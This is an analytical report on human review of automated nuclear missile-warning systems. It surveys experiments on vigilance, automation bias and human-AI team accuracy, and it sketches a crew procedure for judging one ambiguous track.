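A person's check is more independent when they have another source of information. Marsh writes that Missile Warning Center staff telephoned the sensor sites to ask whether the crews there had seen the launch too. Other staff compared the object with more than 4,000 already in space, looked for solar activity and asked what intelligence officers knew. The telephone call can expose a fault in NORAD's computers, because the site's display does not depend on them, but it would not expose a fault in the sensor itself.

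### A crisis and a short clock

A crisis raises the prior probability of an attack. Suppose intelligence suggests that the probability on a given day is now 1 in 100. A single alarm then means a 91% chance of attack, the same as two independent alarms on an ordinary day. Acting on less evidence is reasonable if the intelligence is right. If it is wrong and the true probability is still 1 in 100,000, the crew will put the chance of attack after one alarm at 91% when it is really 1%.

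In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) assume that both the United States and Russia require satellites and radars to agree in normal times but accept either alone in a crisis. Their *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) quotes Blair's explanation that NORAD, in effect, gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two were enough for high confidence. In a crisis the intelligence already pointed to an attack, so one sensor could be enough. Even a sensor that stopped working might count as evidence, because NORAD feared sabotage.

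Intelligence is a separate check only if it is independent of the alarm, and it may not be. A crisis could lead the other side to hold exercises or move its forces, which would worry intelligence officers and give the sensors more confusing events to detect. The veteran official Paul Nitze thought that launching on warning during a crisis would be "inexcusably dangerous", according to the National Security Archive (2019).

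The higher prior also worsens the trade-off of adding a sceptical person. At 1 in 100, one sensor produces about 10 false alarms for every 99 attacks it detects, and the person removes 9 of those alarms but also dismisses 5 of the attacks. If the probability were 1 in 10, as it might be in a regional war, the person would still dismiss 5 of every 99 detected attacks, but there would be only about one false alarm to remove.

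Waiting for a second sensor leaves less time to decide. Barrett and colleagues estimate that in an apparent intercontinental attack, American leaders would most likely have about 15 minutes to decide if both kinds of sensor must agree, and about 20 if one is enough. For a submarine-launched missile, the estimates are practically zero if both must agree and about three minutes if one is enough. They estimate that resolving a doubtful detection takes one to six minutes on average, so the time to decide could run out before anyone knew whether the submarine's missile was real.

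The rule for handling unfinished checks determines which error becomes more common. Suppose the person in the example has time to complete only half of the checks, and judges equally well under either rule. If unfinished checks count as approval, 45% of false alarms and 2.5% of real ones are rejected. If they count as rejection, the figures are 95% and 52.5%, so more than half of real attacks go unreported.

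Automation can therefore also strengthen the human check. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue that automation could give decision-makers more time if they use the technology properly. If faster processing let the person finish every check, they would again reject 90% of false alarms instead of 45%. The gain would disappear if commanders used the extra time to act sooner.

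### What the example leaves out

An enemy can cause errors, which the example treats as accidents that happen at a fixed rate. A sensor that detects 99% of ordinary launches may detect far fewer of those designed to evade it. An attacker could also feed false data to both sensors at once, or stage harmless alarms until the crew stopped taking them seriously. Horowitz and colleagues warn that false data can make neural networks, a kind of software that learns from examples, give wrong answers with high confidence. Measuring error rates accurately in peacetime tests would give little protection against these tactics.

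Alarms in the example are also either on or off, but real evidence comes in degrees. Marsh observed that a massive launch is easier to judge than an apparent single missile, which might be a natural phenomenon or a faulty component. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, extend the theory to events that are not clearly signal or noise. The "1 quiet day in 1,000" is also a simplification. Cazares points out that a system watching a continuous stream of data has no natural unit for counting correct rejections, so the false-alarm probability depends on how someone chooses to divide the stream. False alarms per year would be a sounder measure.

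Finally, the person in the example can only accept or reject the warning. Real crews can report low or medium confidence, ask for more data or recommend a step that commanders can reverse. An early study by the National Security Council's planning board, published by the National Security Archive, noted that bombers, unlike missiles, can be recalled once they are on their way. A 1% chance of attack might justify getting bombers off the ground while the radars look for the missile, but it comes nowhere near justifying a missile launch. However, the other side's warning crews, who must also judge how likely an attack is, could see the bombers taking off as preparation for one.

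## Experiments on people monitoring automated systems

The worked example assumed that a person who judges every case rejects 90% of false alarms, and that a person who relies on the machine copies it 80% of the time. Since the 1940s, psychologists have measured what people do in such situations. The experimenter chooses when a signal appears or the machine is wrong, and counts how many people notice. The drawback is that the participants are often students, the machine fails often, and little depends on the outcome.

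### Rare signals

During the Second World War, radar operators on British anti-submarine patrols missed contacts they should have seen. Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, imitated their task with a blank dial whose pointer moved one step every second. Servicemen watched the dial for two hours and had to respond whenever the pointer jumped two steps, which it did twelve times in each half-hour at irregular intervals. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter or more after that. The half-hour limit on attention that Bainbridge quoted is based on findings like this.

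Mackworth's signals came 24 times an hour, far more often than a warning crew sees a launch. Alarms also alert the crew to launches, so his result applies better to problems that set off no alarm, such as a track the software has misclassified.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and boredom is not the only reason. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for a tool in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also gave up sooner when tools were rare. In later experiments, Wolfe and other colleagues traced the effect mainly to people needing stronger evidence before they reported a tool.

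Signal detection theory gives the threshold that minimises the expected cost of errors:

evidence needed = [P(no target) ÷ P(target)] × [cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss]

Here "evidence needed" is how many times likelier the observation must be if a target is present than if there is none. In an experiment where both errors are equally bad, it is 1 when half the pictures contain a tool and 99 when one in a hundred does, so missing a larger share of the tools can be sensible when they are rare. In the worked example, the first bracket is about 100,000. Whether a crew should demand that much evidence depends on the second bracket, which is a judgement about nuclear war that no experiment can supply.

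Training does not remove the effect. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2013 that newly trained airport screeners also missed more targets when targets were rare. A warning crew that has seen thousands of harmless launches might therefore be slow to accept that one is an attack, even when their displays show it clearly.

### Checking a machine that is usually right

A different problem arises when the rare event is a mistake by the machine. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave 24 people a simplified flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. They were supposed to step in when the system failed to correct one.

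The system's reliability was constant for some participants, at either 87.5% or about 56%, and switched between those two values every ten minutes for others. Participants detected about 33% of the system's failures when its reliability was constant and about 82% when it varied. Whether the constant level was high or low made little difference, which is surprising because a system that misses nearly half the faults warrants little trust. Participants seem to have settled into a routine when the system's behaviour gave them no reason to reassess it.

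In a second experiment, participants only had to monitor the automatic system, and they caught nearly all its failures. This matches Parasuraman and Manzey's later conclusion that complacency occurs only when people have competing tasks. It suggests that a crew is more likely to overlook an error while handling a large salvo than while examining a single track. But the sessions lasted half an hour, much less than a night shift. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) cites evidence that people also perform worse when they have too little to do, so crews may also perform worse on a quiet watch.

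Automation bias can lead people to miss a problem or to follow wrong advice. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, call these errors of omission and commission. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, measured both. They had 80 students do a simulated flight task, half with gauges alone and half with the same gauges plus a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. The computer was right most of the time, but it failed to prompt them about six events and gave a wrong prompt on six others.

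Students who had only gauges responded correctly to 97% of the events that the computer missed, compared with 59% for students who also had the computer. When the computer gave a wrong prompt, the students using it followed the prompt about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it and the researchers had told them that the gauges were always right.

In the terms of the worked example, someone who accepts 65% of false alarms copies the machine about 61% of the time and judges the rest. The invented figure of 80% was therefore somewhat too pessimistic for these students. At 61%, a reviewer would remove about 35% of false alarms instead of 90%. These counts cover only the events on which the computer failed, so they do not show whether it did more harm than good overall.

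The students with the computer could still see every gauge and had the formal authority to disagree with the prompt, but in most cases they followed it. This supports the second proposition, that automation reduces practical authority. Better displays alone would not fix this problem, because the students already had the information.

*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) reports a navigation experiment that provides evidence on the first proposition, that automation reduces understanding. The experiment compared working by hand, full automation and three kinds of shared control in between. People under full automation perceived about as much as people working by hand, but they understood less of what it meant. A crew member who confirms a track aloud could likewise have perceived it without fully understanding what it means.

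### How much the machine does

If automation does harm, it matters whether the harm grows steadily with each further step. Experimenters have tested this by varying the machine's share of the work. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones. Nine were active-duty U.S. Air Force officers or members of the officer training corps. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each person worked two 30-minute missions, one with 7 unexpected changes of plan and one with 13. The researchers assigned three people to each of four levels of automation:

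| Level | What the computer did |
|---|---|
| Manual | Listed each drone's targets and deadlines in a table |
| Passive | Showed the same information as a coloured timeline |
| Active | Added warnings of busy periods and recommended which deadlines to move |
| Super active | Kept the timeline and armed and fired the weapons itself, unless the operator used a veto lasting up to 30 seconds |

The super active level corresponds to step six on Sheridan's scale. It did best on several measures and kept the drones waiting least, but it also led to more strikes on friendly targets than any other level. Although the overall score deducted heavily for those strikes, a commander who looked only at average scores could easily have chosen this level.

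People at the active level did worst, which surprised the researchers. When they saw the computer's predictions of busy periods, they tried to perfect the whole schedule for all four drones and were overwhelmed. On the busier mission, the super active group scored significantly higher than the active group, but not clearly differently from the manual and passive groups. The overall effect of automation on the score was marginal (p = 0.076; chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 8% of the time).

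Mitchell and colleagues also measured the waiting that occurred because operators had not noticed that a drone needed them. It made up 63% of all waiting on the calmer mission and 72% on the busier one. The level of automation had no statistically clear effect on it. But with only three people at each level, one careless participant could account for the extra friendly strikes, and the study could easily have missed a real effect on awareness.

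In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues (2013) pooled 18 experiments and compared them by degree of automation. The degree rises when the machine does more within a stage or takes over a later stage. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* gives alarms as an example. An alarm that names the critical situation is more automated than a general alarm, and a system that also recommends a response is more automated still.

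In the pooled results, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall as the degree of automation rose. But situational awareness also fell, and people did worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because the taller the tree, the harder it falls. The drawbacks appeared most clearly when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action.

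For missile warning, this suggests that better software for combining sensor data should carry less risk than software that recommends what to do. In practice, the two are harder to separate. "High confidence of attack" is formally an interpretation, but on Blair's timeline it also prompts officers to notify the President, so software that produced this assessment would carry much the same risk as software that recommends action.

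### The dispute over professional operators

Most of the evidence for the trade-off comes from simplified tasks, and not all researchers accept that the trade-off applies to complicated workplaces. The engineer David Kaber questioned how useful levels of automation are to designers and worried that individual experiments gave inconsistent results. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that some simplifications and elaborations of the trade-off model could address some of his concerns. Jamieson and Skraaning, also replying to Kaber, doubted that anyone could use experimental data to predict performance in a reasonably complex system. They argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, and that researchers should develop design principles from observations of complex ones.

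In 2020 they supported this with their own evidence. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* drew on realistic simulator studies with professional nuclear plant operators and did not find the predicted trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA means degree of automation). As the title indicates, they accepted that the studies had found no effect but denied that the studies had properly tested the theory.

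A proper test would need conditions that actually differ in how much the automation helps, and the automation would have to fail during the study. Without both, finding no trade-off is weak evidence that none exists. When few professionals are available, a study may also be too small to detect a moderate effect. The critics' main point, however, does not depend on those studies. Eighteen experiments on simplified tasks cannot establish what happens to experienced crews who know their plant and can compare many readings.

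Missile warning lies somewhere between the two settings. Its crews are professionals who work in teams, like the nuclear operators. But a plant operator can compare temperatures, pressures and flows from all over the plant, while a warning crew may have data from only one or two sensors on an object it has been watching for three minutes. In that respect the crew is closer to the students with their gauges. I expect some trade-off in missile warning, but the laboratory results are a poor guide to its size.

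### Advice from an AI

Newer experiments test whether people treat advice differently when they believe it comes from artificial intelligence. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants looked at an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with parts of the aircraft obscured and either 10 or 7 seconds for each.

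After most answers, participants received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the recommendation came from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", whether that adviser had completed extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it, and whether the recommendation was right.

Participants changed their answer 23% of the time overall. When the advice was labelled as AI, the rate was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to 25% in the middle of the range and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answer more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for people with a perfect practice score.

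Changing an answer did not necessarily show automation bias, because the advice was often right. Participants also had good reason to accept help, because they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, when guessing would have given 2.5. Their AI background made only a small difference to whether they switched answers, and the main regressions explained no more than about 2% of the variation in switching. The curve describes how readily people accept advice when they are nearly guessing, which is a very different position from that of an operator with years of experience.

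Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to a more relevant group, 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the 2022 survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They looked for automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

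| Measure | Public, 2022 | Cadets, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Trials in which the person switched to wrong AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated rate when the AI advice was wrong, adjusted for differences between participants | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Trials counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. They also changed their answer more often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5% of cases) than when testing was still under way (4.6%). The public made almost no distinction (11.7% and 11.4%). The paper's summary tables give higher switching rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, but the cadets switched much less often on either set of figures.

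The last row of the table needs more caution. Kahn and colleagues interpret it as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept good advice from a machine, and conclude that this was far more common than automation bias in both groups. But the cadets' figures are based on 516 trials, close to the 519 expected if the researchers counted every easy round with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44%). The advice would have been correct in about 258 of those trials, and the cadets "rejected" it in 229. Cadets who scored 77% in practice would already have been right in most of those rounds. The count of rejections therefore seems to include many cadets whose first answer was correct and matched the advice, so they had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer.

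The comparison also cannot show that military training protects against automation bias. The cadets differed from the public in nationality, knowledge of AI and skill at the task, and they took the test three years later. The gap remains after the statistical model adjusts for some of these differences, including practice scores, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot definitively prove that training is the reason. Their result is still evidence against the assumption that soldiers, who are used to obeying procedures, will defer to a computer more than civilians do.

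### Would a warning crew behave the same way?

Experiments on students could overstate or understate how often a warning crew would follow wrong advice from an automated system. Students lack the knowledge to recognise a suspicious result, so they probably follow wrong advice more often than an expert would, and the cadets' results fit that. But students have used the machine for only an hour or two. An operator who has seen it be right for years has much better grounds for trusting it, and a two-hour experiment cannot reproduce that experience.

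The frequency of failures is a more serious difference. In the 1993 experiment the automatic system missed at least one fault in eight, and Skitka and colleagues' computer went wrong a dozen times, so participants were repeatedly reminded that the machine was fallible. Onnasch and Wickens attribute complacency partly to automation that has worked properly for a long time before its first failure. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera in which people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The experiments therefore probably understate how often a crew would accept a system's first serious error.

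Studying the first failure also takes a great many participants, because each can experience it only once. After that, they know the machine can fail. If researchers tested 300 crews once each and the true rate of missed errors were 1%, all 300 would still catch the error about 5% of the time. A perfect result from 300 crews would therefore only just support a claim that crews miss fewer than 1% of such errors, and no experiment described here tested anywhere near that many trained crews.

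The stakes in these experiments were low. Mitchell and colleagues offered a $50 prize to the best performer, and the West Point cadets earned 0.1% of their course points for taking part. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people become more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes rise. A crew facing an apparent nuclear attack would surely check more carefully than a student facing a simulated engine fault, but it would also be very frightened and have very little time.

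Working conditions could matter as much as the stakes. Heinrich, McAndrew and Pretty (2021) report in *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operations Human-Computer Interaction Technologies* that satellite controllers often spend entire shifts on routine contacts with their spacecraft, working rotating hours in windowless rooms. They found too little research on boredom and complacency in this work. Missile warning crews have more to do than these controllers, who keep satellites running, but the controllers are still closer to a warning crew than students are.

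The experiments suggest that warning crews could make two opposite errors. Research on rare targets predicts that crews will dismiss a real attack because they have never seen one, while research on complacency and automation bias predicts that they will accept a false report of an attack because the system has always been right. The more likely error probably depends on whether the crew has experienced false warnings or only correct reports. Better sensors and software would leave fewer crews with any experience of false warnings, which could make crews less likely to reject the false alarms that remain.

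## Experiments on joint human and machine decisions

To test the third proposition, that people and machines together are more robust than machines alone, an experiment must score the person, the machine and the two together on the same task.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported results for humans alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. On average, the combinations scored below whichever partner did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), which is a small loss by the usual conventions.

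### Better than which partner?

The same combinations scored well above people working alone (g = 0.64). Both results can be true because they use different baselines:

gain over the person = score together − person's score alone

gain over the better partner = score together − the higher of the two separate scores

The table gives three examples, in percentage points. The first two come from an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports the third, a trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors used the language model GPT-4.

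| Task | Person alone | Machine alone | Together | Gain over the person | Gain over the better partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 | +14 | −4 |
| Identifying birds | 81 | 73 | 90 | +9 | +9 |
| Diagnosing patients | 74 | 92 | 76 | +2 | −16 |

A manufacturer could truthfully claim that its system made people 14 points better at spotting fake reviews, even though the system alone would have scored 4 points higher than the people using it. If people do better with software than without it, that is a good reason to give it to a crew, but the case for keeping the crew depends on their adding something the software lacks.

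The pooled results depended most on whether people or the machine performed better, as the hotel and bird tasks also illustrate. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the machine was better, the combination did worse than the machine alone (g = −0.54). A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

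Tasks that required choosing from fixed options showed a loss (g = −0.27), while tasks that required creating something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain small enough to be chance. Classifying a launch means choosing from fixed options, so these averages suggest that adding a crew would lower accuracy if the software alone was already better than the crew. Nobody knows which is better at recognising a nuclear attack, because neither has been tested on a real one.

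The results also varied greatly between experiments. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect. But an update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis* found the same pattern in newer experiments with generative AI, where the combinations beat people alone (g = 0.53) but fell short of the better partner (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without the outlying experiments).

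AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers for the update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. They also excluded rule-based decision aids, which may resemble warning software more closely than a chatbot does. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task, although the researchers treat this as a hypothesis to test. In missile warning, for example, the software might combine measurements while the crew checks launch notices and telephones other sites.

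### Average accuracy and unusual failures

Average accuracy can be high even when people miss the rare cases that matter most. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists used an AI tool to look for 33 kinds of abnormality in X-rays of 40 dogs. Only about 7% of the possible abnormalities were present. The radiologists were right about 90% or 91% of the time, depending on when they saw the AI's answer, and the AI alone was right 94% of the time. Someone who never reported an abnormality would have been right about 93% of the time while missing every abnormality present.

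Conversely, a useful check can lower average accuracy. Suppose a machine makes 10 errors on 10,000 ordinary launches and misclassifies all 10 unusual ones. An operator who reviews its output adds 40 errors on the ordinary launches but corrects 5 on the unusual ones. The machine alone makes 20 errors and the combination makes 55, so a study of average accuracy would show a clear loss. A commander might still want the operator if the 40 added errors were mix-ups between harmless rockets and the 5 corrected errors were false reports of an attack.

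These numbers are invented, and people do not necessarily correct the AI's mistakes in unusual cases. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues that tested this on examples unlike the AI's training data. On three difficult tasks, people working with the AI did no better than the AI alone. This study is the closest test of the third proposition and is evidence against it, though none of the tasks was missile warning.

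The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that tested how wrong suggestions from a machine affect professionals' accuracy. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly.

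Experience protected readers better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 23.3% as unremarkable, compared with 63.3% without AI. The share for very experienced readers did not change. The studies differ in too many ways for us to know why experience helped more in this one, but a warning crew is more like the mammogram readers because it has already seen the machine be right many times.

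People and machines can also both overlook things they were not asked to find. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) gave four language models 64 written radiology cases, each containing a lung nodule and a separate sign of danger. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, the models mentioned the other danger in only 8% to 53% of cases, but they mentioned it in nearly all cases when asked for every significant finding. Shin also cites a study in which 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for nodules failed to report an inserted picture of a gorilla.

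A second operator whose only job is to confirm the machine's track might therefore overlook something odd elsewhere on the screen. In Shin's follow-up test of only 24 cases, a separate model reviewed each case with an open question and recovered every omitted finding. The study is a single-author preprint that used language models to score the answers, but it suggests asking one crew member what else is happening, as well as whether the track is there.

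### Recording a judgement first

An operator who sees the machine's answer first can anchor on it and adjust too little. Recording the operator's judgement beforehand keeps a record of what they thought independently and shows any disagreement with the machine. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reports that studies have repeatedly found gains when a formula combines independent human and machine judgements. The losses in the 2024 analysis came from people who worked directly with the machine's output.

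*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested this procedure alongside two others. Online participants looked at pictures of meals and picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer first, click to request the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. When the AI was wrong, the results were:

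| Condition | Correct answer | Copied the AI's error |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – |
| AI suggestion shown at once | 8% | 64% |
| Answer first, request or wait | 27% | 48% |

The three delaying procedures did not differ reliably. Taken together, they cut copying by a quarter, but people using them still did much worse than people who had no AI. The procedures did not change accuracy across all the meals, and participants found the delayed versions more complex.

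Fogliato and colleagues tested the same idea on veterinary radiologists. Eight recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, and 11 saw the answer together with the X-ray. When the AI flagged an abnormality, 65% of the first group's diagnoses agreed with it, compared with 71% of the second group's. On the findings with the most reliable correct answers, the first group was right more often when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less often when the AI was right (94% against 96%). These differences are small, and overall accuracy was practically the same.

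The main drawback was that radiologists who had committed to a diagnosis changed only 5% of those on which the AI disagreed, so the procedure preserved their mistakes as well as their correct answers. It added little time, with a median of 152 seconds per X-ray compared with 139, a difference that could easily be due to chance in so small a group.

Independent judgements also produce disagreements that somebody must resolve. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* cites a trial in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists who normally read each mammogram. Cancer detection did not fall, but 38% more cases needed arbitration. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* notes that arbitration can correct the AI's errors only when the human readers do not share them. In missile warning, faulty satellite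 data could mislead both the software and the operator.

The breast-screening study gives some reason for optimism about human review. When the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if it came from an AI rather than a colleague. But the AI also raised more false suspicions, and final accuracy was lower when it read first (80.8%, against 85.0% when a colleague did).

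Time pressure works against all these procedures. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared pathologists' own estimates with the ones they gave after seeing an AI's estimate. On average, the pathologists shifted about halfway towards the AI's figure, and the shift appeared larger under time pressure.

### Raw data, confidence and explanations

Operators can check the machine's output against raw sensor data, but access to the data is a weak safeguard on its own. In Skitka's experiment, students with accurate gauges still followed most of the wrong prompts. The nearest controlled test of a better display is Nadine Sarter's study of in-flight icing, which compared a status display, showing pilots what was happening, with a command display, showing them what to do. Either display helped pilots when its information was accurate, but inaccurate information made them perform worse than with no aid.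 The harm was greatest with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

A status display still interprets the data, so this evidence supports leaving out recommendations more than it supports showing raw measurements. It suggests showing a warning crew "object climbing, one satellite view" rather than "report an attack". Raw data would take longer to read and would help only operators who had practised interpreting them.

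Confidence figures are calibrated if they match how often the software is right, so that, for example, it correctly identifies about 80% of the tracks to which it gives 80% confidence. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter found that a display that continually updated the system's confidence helped people match their trust to the system's reliability better than a single overall reliability figure did. However, showing confidence had no significant effect in the 2024 meta-analysis, and in the meals experiment a confidence prompt did no better than an explanation alone.

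Calibration also depends on how common threats were in the test data. Suppose engineers calibrate the software on equal numbers of threats and harmless launches, and it gives a new track 80%. The evidence is then four times likelier from a threat than from a harmless launch. If only 1 track in 1,000 is a threat in service, the odds are:

4 × (1 ÷ 999) ≈ 0.004

The true probability is therefore about 0.4%, although the screen shows 80%. Engineers can correct for this only if they know the real rate. An operator who believed the 80% would trust the machine far too much.

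Explanations are supposed to help operators spot faulty reasoning. In the 2024 meta-analysis, they had no significant effect on how well human-machine combinations performed. In the 2026 update, they were associated with larger gains over people working alone, which is an easier test than outperforming the better of the two partners. Berger and colleagues re-examined the 2024 studies and found that the result may depend on whether participants learned the right answer after each case. Combinations with explanations but no such feedback performed worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.31). Combinations with both tended to perform better (g = 0.30), but the data were also compatible with worse performance.

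Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback, and none varied it experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. Warning crews get feedback on ordinary launches, most of which are identified soon afterwards, but they have never had feedback on a nuclear attack.

An explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In the meals experiment, only 8% of answers were right when people immediately saw a wrong suggestion and its explanation. No group saw the suggestion without an explanation, so we can't tell how much the explanation contributed to the errors. Participants who trusted or liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so operators' preferences are a poor basis for choosing a display.

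### Test events, returned tasks and graceful degradation

Managers can insert simulated launches or software errors into a shift so that operators face serious events more often. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, recommend practising simulated critical events to counter complacency, but they report no experiment. Parasuraman found that people caught far more failures when a system's reliability varied, which indirectly supports the recommendation.

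Tests could do severe harm if test data leaked into the live system, or if a crew used to tests mistook a real attack for another test. They also measure performance only roughly. A crew that caught all 52 errors in a year of weekly tests could still have a true miss rate of up to about 6%.

Adaptive automation changes the machine's share of the work during a shift. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, participants did much the same simulated flight task as in Parasuraman's 1993 experiment, over three half-hour sessions. One group monitored the engines by hand for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, then handed the task back to the machine. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* lists this work among studies in which adaptive automation improved performance or awareness, reduced workload, or preserved skills.

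The naval paper proposes that automation should do more when operators are busy and less when work is quiet. Under this approach, a warning crew could classify routine launches by hand on a quiet watch while the software runs unseen as a backup. The work would be slower and possibly less accurate for ten minutes, and a salvo could begin during the handover.

Graceful degradation means a system loses performance gradually and alerts its operator as it nears its limits. Cowen and Williams give the example of an unmanned boat with seaweed around its propeller. The automation keeps the boat in position by running the engine harder, which hides the problem until the engine can do no more. A display showing how fast the engine was compensating would warn the operator earlier. Missile warning software could likewise show that it was estimating a track from one satellite because it had lost the other.

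The idea is sensible, but Cowen and Williams do not test it. It would not help with an object like the imaginary research rocket, which the software would not identify as unusual. The warnings also compete for attention, as the predictions of busy periods did in Mitchell's drone experiment.

### One ambiguous track

Suppose that on a quiet night one satellite detects a rocket climbing from a region with both a missile base and a space launch site. The software labels it an intercontinental missile with 70% confidence, and no other satellite can see it. On Blair's timeline, the crew has about 180 seconds after the first data arrive to make its first assessment.

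The table applies the measures that have some experimental support. The lengths of the 30-second wait and ten-minute handover come from the experiments, and the radar time follows from Blair's timeline. The other times are assumptions that a crew would need to test in a simulator.

| Step | Seconds | Use before the first assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| The track builds on the screen with the software's label hidden | 30 | Yes |
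| The operator studies the path and heat data and records "missile", "space launch" or "unsure" | 20 | Yes |
| The label appears with its confidence trend but no recommended response | 10 | Yes |
| If the two disagree, the crew checks launch notices and telephones another site | 60 | Yes |
| The crew chief settles the assessment and sends it | 20 | Yes |
| The crew waits before seeing the label | 30 | No, since recording a judgement does the same job |
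| The operator reads an explanation | 25 | No, the benefit is too uncertain |
| Radar confirms the track | At least 540 | Too slow |
| The operator takes over classification for practice | 600 | Too slow, so do it on earlier quiet watches |

The chosen steps take 80 seconds if the operator and software agree and 140 seconds if they disagree, which leaves 40 seconds to spare. The 60-second check takes the longest, but it is the only step that brings in information from outside the satellite and its software. Commanders should decide beforehand what the crew reports if nobody answers the telephone. Otherwise the operator may give way to the software simply because time is running out.

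A short-range missile might leave only 60 seconds, which the first three steps would use up before the crew could send a report. The crew would have to skip the recorded judgement or make it while the track was still forming, and would have no time for the telephone call. In a salvo of 200 missiles, one operator would need 4,000 seconds, or more than an hour, to record a judgement on every track.

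Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, addressed the same problem by varying the human share of the work in an air and missile defence simulation. People made the decisions in the low-stress scenario, AI assisted them in two moderate-stress scenarios, and the high-stress scenario was fully automated. Applied to missile warning, this would mean that software sorts a salvo and the crew records a judgement only on a single doubtful track.

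## Records of false warnings of nuclear attack

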